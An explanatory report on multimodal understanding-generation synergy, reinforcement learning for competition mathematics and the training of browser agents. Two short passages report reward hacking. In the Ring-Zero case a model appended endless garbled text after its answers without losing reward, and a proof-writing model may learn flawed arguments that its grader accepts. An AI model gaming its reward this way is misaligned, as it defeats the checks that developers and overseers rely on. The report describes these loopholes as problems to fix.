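*Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (Wu, Diao and colleagues, September 2026) reports the most detailed experiment of this kind. Every model started from the same small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, and trained for 210,000 steps. The models read raw pixels and produce pixels by flow matching, with no pretrained image encoder or autoencoder. A pretrained component would bring its own knowledge of images, making it hard to tell what joint training had contributed.

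Wu and colleagues trained an understanding-only model, a generation-only model and a joint model for each of two designs. In the "dense" design, all tokens go through the language model's weights. In the second, text still uses those weights, but all image tokens go through a new set that starts out random. They then built a third design, in which text and the images the model reads go through the language model's weights, and only the image it is generating gets separate weights. BAGEL divides its weights in much the same way.

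| Design | Training | General questions | Reading text in images | Visual and spatial questions | Following prompts (GenEval2) | Predicted human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | One task each | 67.8 | 72.0 | 60.7 | 51.2 | 7.05 |
| Dense | Joint | 68.7 | 72.1 | 61.8 | 51.0 | 5.92 |
| Separate weights for all images | One task each | 64.2 | 66.8 | 59.5 | 57.6 | 7.72 |
| Separate weights for all images | Joint | 61.6 | 62.1 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 7.97 |
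| Separate weights for drawing only | Joint | 69.0 | 72.1 | 62.4 | 64.0 | 7.90 |

Joint training made the dense model slightly better at understanding images and worse at making them. The pictures looked worse, but the model followed prompts about as well as before. With separate weights for all images, image-making improved but understanding got worse. Wu and colleagues conclude that when both tasks have to use the same weights, one tends to dominate.

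Understanding, the task that came to dominate, still gained somewhat from training alongside image generation. The researchers froze the dense models and trained small networks on their internal vectors to classify images, outline objects and estimate depth. The jointly trained model's vectors worked better for these tasks than the understanding-only model's, especially in the early and middle layers. In the design with separate weights for all images, joint training brought the vectors for images closer to those for their captions.

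The third design avoids the trade-off, but Wu and colleagues trained no single-task versions of it, so it has to be compared with single-task versions of other designs. When it isn't drawing, it processes tokens exactly as the dense model does, which makes the dense understanding-only model a reasonable control. The joint model beats that control by 1.2 points on general questions and 1.7 on visual and spatial ones. For drawing, the nearest control is the generation-only model with separate image weights, which scores 57.6 on GenEval2, compared with 64.0 for the joint model. Some of the gain may come from training the third design to rebuild pictures from half-masked copies, a task that made up 20% of its training mix and was absent from the controls' training.

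How much joint training helps also depends on whether the model reads and draws images in the same format. *Cross-Task Generalization Between Understanding and Generation in Unified Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares 7-billion-parameter models trained on synthetic smartwatch faces and photographs of celebrities. The default training set had 60,000 questions, 60,000 captions and 60,000 drawing examples. Some models used a codebook tokenizer for images, and others used vectors from SigLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with text. Most models trained on both understanding and drawing beat those trained on only one, and the gains were generally larger when input and output images shared a format.

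To test whether the match mattered, Zhang and colleagues applied a random but reversible transformation to the input vectors, which removes no information. The understanding-only models scored about the same as before (one went from 76.6 to 78.2 on the watches, another from 80.5 to 78.9). The joint models got worse, and some fell below their single-task controls. A network seems to need to be able to relate the images it reads to the images it draws before one task can help the other.

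The image-generation results from this experiment are weaker evidence because the models generated images so poorly. The generation-only model had an FID (lower is better) of 210.9 on watches and 357.0 on faces, against 16.8 for the large Transfusion model on different images. Improvements in such poor generators may not carry over to a capable one. The results also depended on the balance of the data, since adding examples of one task often helped the other at first, then stopped helping or did harm.

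### Tasks that share knowledge

Wu and colleagues next asked whether the benefit is greater when both tasks need the same knowledge. They trained their third design on pairs of related tasks. General-purpose data made up half of each mix, and they removed anything related to the tested task from that half.

The geometry experiment is the most informative because it has a text control. One model learned from 965,000 geometry and mathematics problems. Another also learned to draw and edit geometric diagrams. A third, the text control, was trained on the same extra diagrams but learned only to describe them or how one differed from another.

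| Training | Geometry3K | PGPS9K | MathVerse | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems only | 59.9 | 72.4 | 60.1 | 71.8 |
| Problems and describing diagrams | 63.6 | 73.9 | 59.1 | 73.6 |
| Problems and drawing diagrams | 65.4 | 73.4 | 63.2 | 74.3 |

Describing the diagrams added an average of 1.5 points across the four tests, and drawing them added 3.0. So about half of the apparent benefit of drawing comes from seeing more diagrams. The remaining 1.5 points are good evidence that drawing itself helps, though describing did slightly better on PGPS9K.

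The second pair of tasks used SVG, a format that stores a picture as code for lines and shapes. One task was to write the code for an icon, and the other was to draw the icon from its code. Joint training raised the score for writing code from 80.6 to 81.7 and the score for drawing from 80.2 to 86.5. The jointly trained model was also better at answering questions about an icon when it had only the code.

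The third pair concerned three-dimensional space. The understanding task was to answer questions about depth, viewpoint and camera movement. The drawing tasks included showing a room after the camera has moved and filling in a missing video frame. Joint training raised the average over nine understanding benchmarks from 57.2 to 59.0, with gains on eight of them, and drawing improved as well. But the drawing tasks added more than three million examples, many of them views of indoor rooms, and this experiment had no text control, so the understanding gain could come partly from seeing those rooms.

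The same doubt applies to a more realistic test by Zhang and colleagues. They added 350,000 drawing examples to the training of LLaVA-1.5, an open model that answers questions about images. One of the resulting models improved on six of eight benchmarks, rising from 30.6 to 34.4 on MM-Vet, for example. The original LLaVA wasn't trained on the extra images, so the gains could come from having more data rather than from learning to draw.

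### Facts that a model can draw but not state

If drawing practice adds to what a model knows, the model should be able to use the new knowledge in text. Li, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, tested this with invented facts. For example, they showed a model about 25 pictures of the jersey of a fictional player, Arvenbrock, always with the number 10. The prompts named the player but never gave the number. The researchers then asked the model for the number in text, with no picture. They used 50 facts in each of seven categories, including colours, shapes, jersey numbers and book titles.

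Guessing would get 16.0% right on average. After drawing practice alone, only one of three models beat that, and not by much.

| Model | Draws the fact correctly | States it after drawing practice alone | States it after added text examples | States it after added mixed examples | Draws first, then answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 31.4% | 8.9% | 15.4% | 17.1% | 20.6% |
| GLM-Omni | 54.0% | 14.6% | 12.6% | 26.9% | 41.1% |
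| SenseNova-U1 | 61.1% | 20.0% | 28.0% | 28.6% | 34.9% |

SenseNova-U1 drew 88% of the jersey numbers correctly and stated none of them.

Li and colleagues then added text questions and answers for half of the facts and tested the models on the other half. The added text helped two of the three models. Mixed examples, in which the model draws the object, looks at its own picture and then answers, gave higher averages for all three. When the researchers kept these examples but stopped training GLM-Omni on the image portions, its score fell from 26.9% to 13.7%, so training on the drawing was important. The gains were uneven across categories, and no model could state any of the held-out jersey numbers or book titles. Each category had 25 test facts, so a single answer changes its score by four points.

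The models did better still when they could draw before answering. GLM-Omni's accuracy on jersey numbers rose from 0% to 36%. The facts were in the weights, but the model could retrieve many of them only by generating an image. BAGEL showed a similar problem in the other direction, since it drew better after first writing out the relevant facts.

Zhang and colleagues left weather symbols out of the captions for their smartwatch images and kept them in only about 5% of the questions. Models that also learned to draw the watches recognised the weather much better than models that didn't. The prompts probably explain why this result seems to contradict the experiment with invented facts. Zhang and colleagues' drawing prompts included words such as "cloudy", so the model could learn which word went with which symbol. In the experiment with invented facts, the answer never appeared in words. Drawing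 practice may therefore teach a model what a word looks like, but not how to put into words something it has only seen.

Changing an existing piece of knowledge gives a similar result. Wang and colleagues retrained three unified models on about 100 altered or new facts, for example by teaching them to call a microwave oven a rice cooker. Training on text answers changed the answers but barely changed the drawings, and training on drawings did the reverse. This shows that a change doesn't spread automatically, but the test was small and the training narrow, so it could still be possible for one to spread.

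The drawing side of a model can also hold visual detail that the understanding side misses. In *What Generation Knows*, Ru, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 2,084 pairs of images that differ in one small respect, such as an object's position. In all six, the vectors used for drawing responded more strongly to these changes than the vectors used for understanding. They then built a module that passes the drawing vectors to the part of the network that answers questions. Across five benchmarks, three models with the module scored 3.6 to 6.0 points higher on average than the same models with ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions.

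This doesn't show that learning to draw improved the models' understanding. Many unified models take their drawing vectors from an autoencoder, so the benefit could come from a more detailed copy of the image. The module also had its own training on a million images, which the ordinary fine-tuning lacked.

### Different answers in text and in pictures

Wang and colleagues used 646 questions to measure the gap between the two skills in finished models. On questions about world knowledge, BAGEL got 88% right when answering in text and 59% when answering in pictures. On reasoning questions, it got 36% right in text and 5% in pictures. They also calculated a gap score from 0 (no gap) to 100, adjusted for task difficulty. BAGEL scores 72 and GPT-Image-1 scores 51. Better models don't always have smaller gaps.

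A gap of this kind is compatible with synergy, because joint training could improve both skills and still leave drawing the harder one. To rule out a benefit, the researchers would have to train the same model without one of the tasks and compare. The gap does show that these models don't have one store of knowledge that they can use equally well for both kinds of answer.

Jiang and colleagues asked models to write their answers inside an image, but the results are weaker evidence than they first appear. BAGEL's correctness score was 77 out of 100 in text and 0.2 in pictures. But even on the control task, which supplied the correct answer, it scored only 11, and the other unified models scored 4 or less. Most of these models can't write legible answers in pictures, so the test barely measures whether they can use their knowledge there. The near-zero correlation between the two drawing tasks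 is also unsurprising, because almost every score is close to zero. Qwen-Image's results are more informative, because it scored 48 when it had the answer and 7 when it had to work it out, so poor lettering can't explain its whole failure. But Qwen-Image is an attached generator, not a network trained both to make images and to understand them.

### One model against a planner and an executor

Some tasks require both understanding an image and making one. If a user uploads a photo of an ice cream and asks how it will look after an hour in the sun, the system has to recognise the ice cream, work out that it will melt and draw the result. Wu and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. In the first, a single model reasoned, wrote an explicit editing instruction and drew the picture. In the second, a planner model wrote the instruction, and an executor model drew the picture from the photo,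 the user's request and that instruction. All three models started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same examples.

On the RISEBench benchmark, the single model scored 18.9% and the pair scored 16.7%, a difference of eight of the 360 test cases. The pair did better on the logic problems. On KRIS-Bench, the single model led by 68.3 to 66.5 and was ahead in all three categories. The single model's advantage is probably real but small.

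Both systems wrote the instruction in words, so the single model's advantage must come from something other than that step. Its drawing weights could use all its earlier reasoning, while the executor received the planner's instruction but not the reasoning behind it. Training also adjusted the single model's planning and drawing together. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations. It also doesn't show which system a company should build, because a company that uses two models can choose a much stronger planner.

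### Beating a specialist as evidence of synergy

Retraining models with and without each task is expensive, and outsiders can't do it with closed models. *On Path to Multimodal Generalist* (Fei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a shortcut to rate over 100 models on more than 700 tasks. Its General-Level scale has five levels, with specialists at level 1 and models that handle many tasks without synergy between them at level 2. Level 3 requires synergy within understanding or within generation, level 4 requires it across the two, and level 5 extends it to language.

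The project's own page, *Does higher performance across tasks indicate a stronger capability of MLLM*, starts from the strict definition, in which a model trained on two tasks has to beat the same model trained on either one. With 700 tasks there are almost 245,000 pairs to check. In slides for a talk, Fei (2025) explains the substitute: if a generalist beats the best specialist at a task, this counts as evidence of synergy. For $M$ understanding tasks, the score at level 3 is

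$$S_C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \sigma_i \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[\sigma_i \ge \sigma_i^{\text{specialist}}\big],$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the generalist's score on task $i$. A task on which the generalist falls short of the specialist adds nothing.

A model that beats specialists doesn't necessarily have synergy, even if, as Fei argues, a model with more synergy is more likely to beat them. The generalist may win because it is larger or newer, or because it has more relevant training data. Data alone can make a large difference. In Ru and colleagues' experiments, ordinary fine-tuning without any image generation raised Janus-Pro's score on questions about pathology images from 16.9 to 51.8. If a gain like that took a model past the best specialist, General-Level would count it as synergy.

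The shortcut also misses real benefits. Learning to draw diagrams raised the Geometry3K score of Wu and colleagues' model by 5.5 points, but the model would get no credit for this on General-Level if a specialist still scored higher. The scale is a reasonable way to find models that are strong at many tasks, but it can't show why they are strong.

### Visual tasks in a video generator

In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that training on generation alone can produce skills usually counted as understanding. "Zero-shot" means that the model receives no examples of the task and no extra training for it. The researchers gave Veo 3, Google's video generator, a still image and a written instruction, then judged the resulting clip. For example, they asked for a video of the scene turning into an outline drawing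 to test edge detection, and a video of a marker moving to the exit to test maze solving.

The researchers generated 18,384 clips, covering 62 tasks they judged by eye and seven they measured. Veo 3 solved 78% of five-by-five mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2. Veo 3 scored 0.77 on edge detection, where the best specialised system scored 0.90. It did poorly on visual analogies that involved reflecting or rotating a shape.

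Counting the best of ten attempts makes a model look more reliable than it is. If all the mazes were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that solved a maze on only one attempt in seven would also solve about 78% of them within ten. Google hasn't published Veo 3's training data, so outsiders can't check how many mazes or outline drawings it contained, and "not trained for the task" can only mean that nobody set the task as a training goal.

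Another problem is that a language model rewrites the user's prompt before Veo 3 receives it, and might solve part of the task. Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledged this and checked that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably solve several of the key tasks, including the mazes, from the image alone.

Later tests in 2025 were less favourable. Ziyu Guo and colleagues, in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, tested Veo 3 on twelve kinds of reasoning. It did fairly well at locating details and keeping short movements consistent, but badly at long chains of cause and effect, strict geometry and abstract logic. They concluded that such models weren't yet reliable reasoners on their own. In *Thinking with Video*, Jingqi Tong and colleagues found that OpenAI's Sora 2 could answer many written mathematics problems in its videos, but they suspected that the prompt rewriter was solving them.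 Another video generator, Wan2.5, lost almost all its accuracy when they turned off its rewriter. These tests are a year old and provide little evidence about the video generators of late 2026.

The rewriter is less likely to explain Veo 3's ability to outline objects, because that task depends more on the image than on the prompt. Veo 3's results on this task fit Wu and colleagues' finding that training a network to draw improves its internal description of a scene. But they are not evidence of synergy, because Google published no comparison between Veo 3 and a version also trained on understanding.

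## How a base model is trained to solve competition mathematics

Pretraining exposes a base model to a great deal of mathematics, but the model uses it unreliably. Given a contest problem, it may start a sensible solution and then make a mistake partway through. Developers fix this mainly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the attempts that reached the right answer more probable. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) suits this method well because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

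### Rewarding correct solutions

In this kind of training, the reward $r(x,y)$ is 1 if attempt $y$ at problem $x$ has the right final answer and 0 otherwise. The developer wants to maximise the average reward, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]$.

The checker outputs only "right" or "wrong", so calculus can't show how to improve an answer. But it can show how to change the probability of each attempt:

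$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

This is the policy gradient. The term $\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the attempt's tokens, the same quantity pretraining raises for ordinary text. So the method is a bit like pretraining on the model's own output, except that failed attempts have no weight.

Most recipes replace the raw reward with a comparison between attempts. In 2024 Zhihong Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes $G$ attempts at one problem, and each attempt receives an advantage,

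$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Suppose that two of eight attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each right attempt then gets $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. Training raises the probability of the two right attempts and lowers that of the other six.

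If only one attempt in eight is right, that attempt's advantage is larger, about +2.65. If only one is wrong, that attempt's advantage is about −2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out.

The program usually makes several updates from one batch of attempts, and it has to stop any of them from going too far. In the version that *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) sets out, it maximises the average of

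$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big).$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in attempt $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the new probability of its token $t$ divided by the old one. Once a token's probability has moved far enough in the right direction, the clip keeps further movement from improving the objective. Every token in an attempt has the same advantage, so training also reinforces any pointless detour in a correct solution.

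In January 2025, DeepSeek reported using reinforcement learning to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a base model, with no worked solutions. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the rewards as simple rules about correctness and format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) acknowledges that the model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added stages of training on examples to produce the finished R1. R1 scored 79.8%, which suggests that the extra stages improved readability much more than mathematical ability.

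Even a simple reward can have loopholes. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an early format rule that let the model add endless garbled text after its answer without losing reward. The researchers fixed this by giving credit only to responses that ended properly.

### What the base model contributes

In GRPO, if every attempt in a group is wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. If a base model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem, a group of 16 attempts will include a success only about 1.6% of the time. With a 10% chance, the figure is about 81%. A better base model therefore learns from more of the problems, and sooner.

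Tang and colleagues compared two base models from the Chinese company Ant Group, one with 104 billion parameters and one with a trillion. The larger model reached 89.1% on the 2024 AIME after 3,600 steps of reinforcement learning, while the smaller one reached only 71.7% after 5,200. The smaller model scored 86.2% when the researchers instead trained its base version on solutions from an expert model (apparently the larger one). It was therefore capable of much better results than it had achieved through reinforcement learning.

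Developers can also start with easier problems and move to harder ones as the model improves, so that some attempts always succeed. Tang and colleagues did this while letting the model's responses grow from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. They still describe the knowledge from pretraining as a rigid upper bound, and say that reinforcement learning can't produce a proof technique that the pretraining data lacked.

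### Whether training creates ability or makes it reliable

Researchers have argued about that upper bound since 2025. Their main measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each try, its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@100, the chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds, is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. A model that almost always fails on a single try may therefore already be able to solve the problem occasionally.

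Suppose that, for two such problems, training raises the chance of solving one to 60% and lowers the chance of solving the other to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 2% to 30%, while average pass@100 falls from 87% to 50%. The model is now much more useful to someone who asks once, but it can no longer solve the second problem.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one try, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 tries. A base model could solve nearly all the 2024 AIME problems that its trained version could. The researchers concluded that the training they studied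 made existing solutions more likely and didn't add new ones.

Some correct answers could be lucky guesses, since a program that picked AIME answers at random would hit the right one within 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems the models rarely solved. For 24 of the 25 hardest such problems in a set of school mathematics questions, the base model had at least one valid solution. The researchers found the same pattern in programming, where code is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck. Their evidence that base models would readily produce the trained models' reasoning is weaker, because that analysis used only two AIME problems.

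Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that a fall in pass@k can hide new abilities. If a model solves a problem once in eight tries, its estimated pass@256 is already almost exactly 1, so more practice on that problem can't raise it. But the practice narrows the range of solutions the model tries, which can hurt its performance on other problems. In their experiment, continuing training from the fifth pass through the data to the twentieth raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

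They also followed problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. When they trained only on problems with no correct attempt in the current group, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Their method can learn from these problems even though there is no correct attempt to reinforce because, unlike GRPO, it penalises wrong attempts even when every attempt is wrong. Making common mistakes less likely makes other answers more likely, and these may include a correct one.

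This is good evidence that coverage doesn't have to shrink, but weaker evidence that it grows much. The final version of the method matched the base model's pass@256 on one benchmark and beat it by less than half a point on two others. The large gain, from 53.3% to 63.3%, came on the 2025 AIME, which has only 30 problems, so the gain was three problems. A problem with no success in 256 tries may also have been solvable all along. If the chance of success on each try is one in a thousand, all 256 tries will fail about 77% of the time.

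*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses mainly to borderline problems, which the base model solves only occasionally. With few attempts per problem, training can converge on a wrong approach before the model produces a right one.

The trillion-parameter experiment by Tang and colleagues falls between the two positions. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They interpret this as a period of discovery followed by a longer period of sharpening.

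*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) questions whether learning new skills is really different from becoming more reliable at familiar ones. A long solution succeeds only if every step does, so the chances multiply. A model that is 80% reliable on each step completes a 50-step proof about once in 70,000 tries. At 95%, it completes the proof about once in 13. Training that only makes familiar steps more reliable can therefore make a practically unsolvable problem solvable. I find this the most helpful way to think about the dispute, because Yue and colleagues can be right about where the steps come from and their critics can be right about what the model can do with them.

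### Computation at the time of answering

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts gives the right answer, but a user still has to find that answer. At a 2% success rate, 100 attempts give two right answers and 98 wrong ones on average. Taking the most common answer may work if the wrong answers are all different, but if they agree with each other, the user needs a way to check which answers are right.

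A model can use test-time compute either to make many attempts or to reason for longer within a single attempt. Longer reasoning lets it try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Tang and colleagues trained one model to work at three levels of effort, so their results show how much the extra reasoning helps when the weights stay the same. In the table, HMMT is a contest run by Harvard and MIT students, and IMOAnswerBench contains olympiad problems with short answers.

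| Effort | Average tokens per answer | AIME 2026 | HMMT, February 2026 | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,353 | 68.8% | 52.5% | 54.1% |
| Medium | 8,085 | 90.8% | 74.1% | 70.8% |
| High | 20,817 | 91.4% | 78.4% | 72.7% |

The first increase in effort helps a great deal on all three tests, while the second barely helps on the AIME and helps somewhat more on HMMT. But length by itself adds little. During training, the models' answers also grew longer on easy problems they already solved every time. In a test with the smaller model, doubling the permitted length nearly doubled the average response length but hardly changed the reward.

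### Grading a written proof

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, has six problems worth seven points each. Contestants have to prove their answers, and a correct number with a faulty argument earns few points, so checking only the final answer isn't enough to train a model for it. Expert graders can judge a proof, but they are far too slow to score the huge number of attempts that training requires.

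One solution is to have the model write the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The reward is then as dependable as one based on an AIME answer, but a person or program has to translate the problem into Lean first, and the model has to write in a much less familiar style.

A language model can also act as the grader. Tang and colleagues switched to one when their problems became too hard for simple matching, but it only compared the response with a known answer. In November 2025, DeepSeek went further with DeepSeekMath-V2, training a grader to give a proof 1 for a complete argument, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. A second check tested whether the faults the grader listed were real. The grader's score then served as the reward for the model that wrote the proofs. That model may learn to produce flawed arguments that the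 grader accepts, so the grader has to keep improving too.

### The 2025 olympiad

In 2024, Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof searched for proofs in the formal language Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a program for geometric deduction. People translated the problems into formal language by hand. The systems solved four problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. They took up to three days on a problem, while human contestants get four and a half hours for each set of three problems.

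A year later, OpenAI and Google both reached gold with language models that read the official problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limits. Each model solved the first five problems and scored 35 out of 42, exactly the gold threshold, while five students had perfect scores. Neither model solved the sixth problem, and OpenAI's offered no solution to it.

Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, collects the statements OpenAI's researchers made on 19 July. Their experimental model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or internet access. OpenAI recruited three former IMO medallists, who graded each proof independently and agreed on the final scores, whereas the contest's own coordinators graded Google's proofs. Alexander Wei of OpenAI shared the model's proofs on GitHub the same day, so other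 mathematicians could check them.

Google used an advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel and combines them. This version had the extra training and the collection of solutions listed in Deep Think's model card, and Google also gave it more time and some general hints about IMO problems. It scored 35 points, or 83%, while the faster Deep Think that Google released in August scored 60.7%. Thinking time probably explains some of the difference, though Google described the two only as variations of one model.

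Yichen Huang and Lin Yang tested test-time compute more cleanly by having the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly check and repair its own proofs. It solved five of the six problems this way, compared with a score of 31.6% without the procedure. In their first version, two of the prompts also gave the model a little help by suggesting a method.

OpenAI's researchers stressed that theirs was not "an IMO-specific model" and credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and test-time compute. Unlike in 2024, a language model no longer needed a formal language or a geometry program to write olympiad proofs. The same methods could in principle apply to any task with a usable grader.

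But neither company showed that its model was as general as "general-purpose" can suggest. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had spent months collecting and training on high-quality mathematical data, so the model had plenty of practice in the subject even if nobody built it for this contest. OpenAI said its techniques worked on tasks that are hard to verify, but it didn't explain them or publish results from other fields at the time. Neither company disclosed how much computation it used or how many attempts ran in parallel. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that such details matter a great deal, because students would also score far higher if they could work as a team for days and hand in only their best solution.

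### The results of 2026

A year later, dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, earned all 42 points at the July contest in Shanghai, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). It is the lightest of three models in its family, so a perfect score evidently did not require the largest available network. Huawei also announced a perfect score. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), the companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and RedNote said that the contest's organisers graded its solutions. Seven of the 666 students scored 42. An investor who informally tested four other AI systems on the problems reported that each scored 42.

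Models soon did well on harder tests too. FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, has problems written by professional mathematicians, with answers that a program can check. The record on Tier 4, its research-level set, was 13% in October 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6% on the revised set, compared with 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 83.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) adds that AI had by then solved every Tier 4 problem at least once, and that Epoch AI considered the test saturated.

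Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents a successor benchmark of 68 significant research problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean on a fixed budget. The benchmark doesn't need known answers, because Lean can check a proof that no person has seen.

Models were already contributing to research by then. OpenAI published two results on prime numbers along with Astra. Astra helped show that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart. The best bound had been 246 for more than a decade before Julia Stadlmann lowered it to 240. Astra also improved a term in a bound on large gaps between primes that had stood for more than 80 years. OpenAI released both proofs with an abridged version of the model's reasoning and materials for verifying the results.

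In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

These results show that any limit set by the base model does not prevent new mathematics, and that experiments on 7-billion-parameter models are a poor guide to what the largest systems can do. No base model would write a proof like that in any realistic number of single attempts, but this doesn't prove that reinforcement learning creates new ability, because the base models have changed as well. If a developer trains a new base model on solutions from an older reasoning model, the new model starts with skills that the older one acquired through reinforcement learning.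 Yue and colleagues themselves found that training on a stronger model's solutions expands what a model can solve.

Checking steps while the model answers could also account for much of the progress. In the earlier example of a 50-step proof with 80% reliability per step, the model has a one in 70,000 chance of finishing the proof. If a checker such as Lean can reject bad steps and the model has five tries at each one, that chance rises to about 98%, with no change to the weights. To separate the effects of training and search, a company would have to give a base model and its trained version the same checker and budget on the same research problems. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published that comparison.

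## How a base model is trained to use a web browser

Developers train browser agents with much the same reinforcement learning they use for mathematics models. But booking an appointment can take dozens of actions, so even a small error rate can ruin the task. Each action also changes the page that the model receives next, so the developer needs websites for the model to practise on.

### From a screenshot to a click

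Google's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025) demonstrates the agent with an appointment. The user wants the details of any pet living in California copied from a sign-up page into a spa's customer database, and then a visit with a named specialist on 10 October, any time after 8 a.m. An ordinary program runs the model in a loop:

1. The program sends the model the request, a screenshot and a list of recent actions.
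2. The model generates some reasoning and an action.
3. The program carries out the action in the browser.
4. The program takes a new screenshot and starts again, until the model signals that the task is finished or needs the user.

The model acts in the browser by outputting text. In an example from Google's *Computer use*, it outputs the word "click", the coordinates x = 450 and y = 120, and a short note that the target is the search box. The coordinates refer to a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, so on a screen 1,440 pixels wide and 900 high, the program controlling the browser clicks 648 pixels from the left and 108 from the top. Typing and scrolling work the same way. A language model can already output all these actions as tokens, so, unlike an image generator, it doesn't need a new decoder.

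Some agents receive the page as a text list of its buttons, fields and labels. Others, including the agent in *Qwen-CUA* (2026), receive only screenshots, which lets them operate almost any program with a window. But screenshots take up a lot of the model's input, so Qwen-CUA keeps at most 20 of them. It replaces older ones with a placeholder, ten at a time, and keeps its own reasoning and actions. If an appointment time appeared only in a screenshot that has been replaced, and the model never wrote it down, the model no longer has access to it.

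### What the base model already has

Pretraining on web pages, images and code teaches a model much of what a browser agent needs. The model can read text in images, and its training data includes enough booking forms for it to predict that a choice of date comes before a choice of time. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes agents built on Qwen3.5 rather than a language-only model, and attributes that choice to Qwen3.5's reasoning and its ability to locate things on a screen.

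Post-training teaches the model to use this knowledge to click accurately and to keep going for hundreds of steps. It also teaches habits not found in web pages. For example, OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes training the model behind Operator to ask the user before submitting an order or sending an email.

The same announcement lists small trials that show how much practice matters. The agent made a shopping list in a to-do app ten times out of ten, but formatted text in an unfamiliar online editor only four times out of ten. When OpenAI asked it to find a concert hall in London, it succeeded three times out of ten. With an exact end time and a hint to check the site's filters, it succeeded eight times. So the agent could use the filters but didn't reliably do so without a hint.

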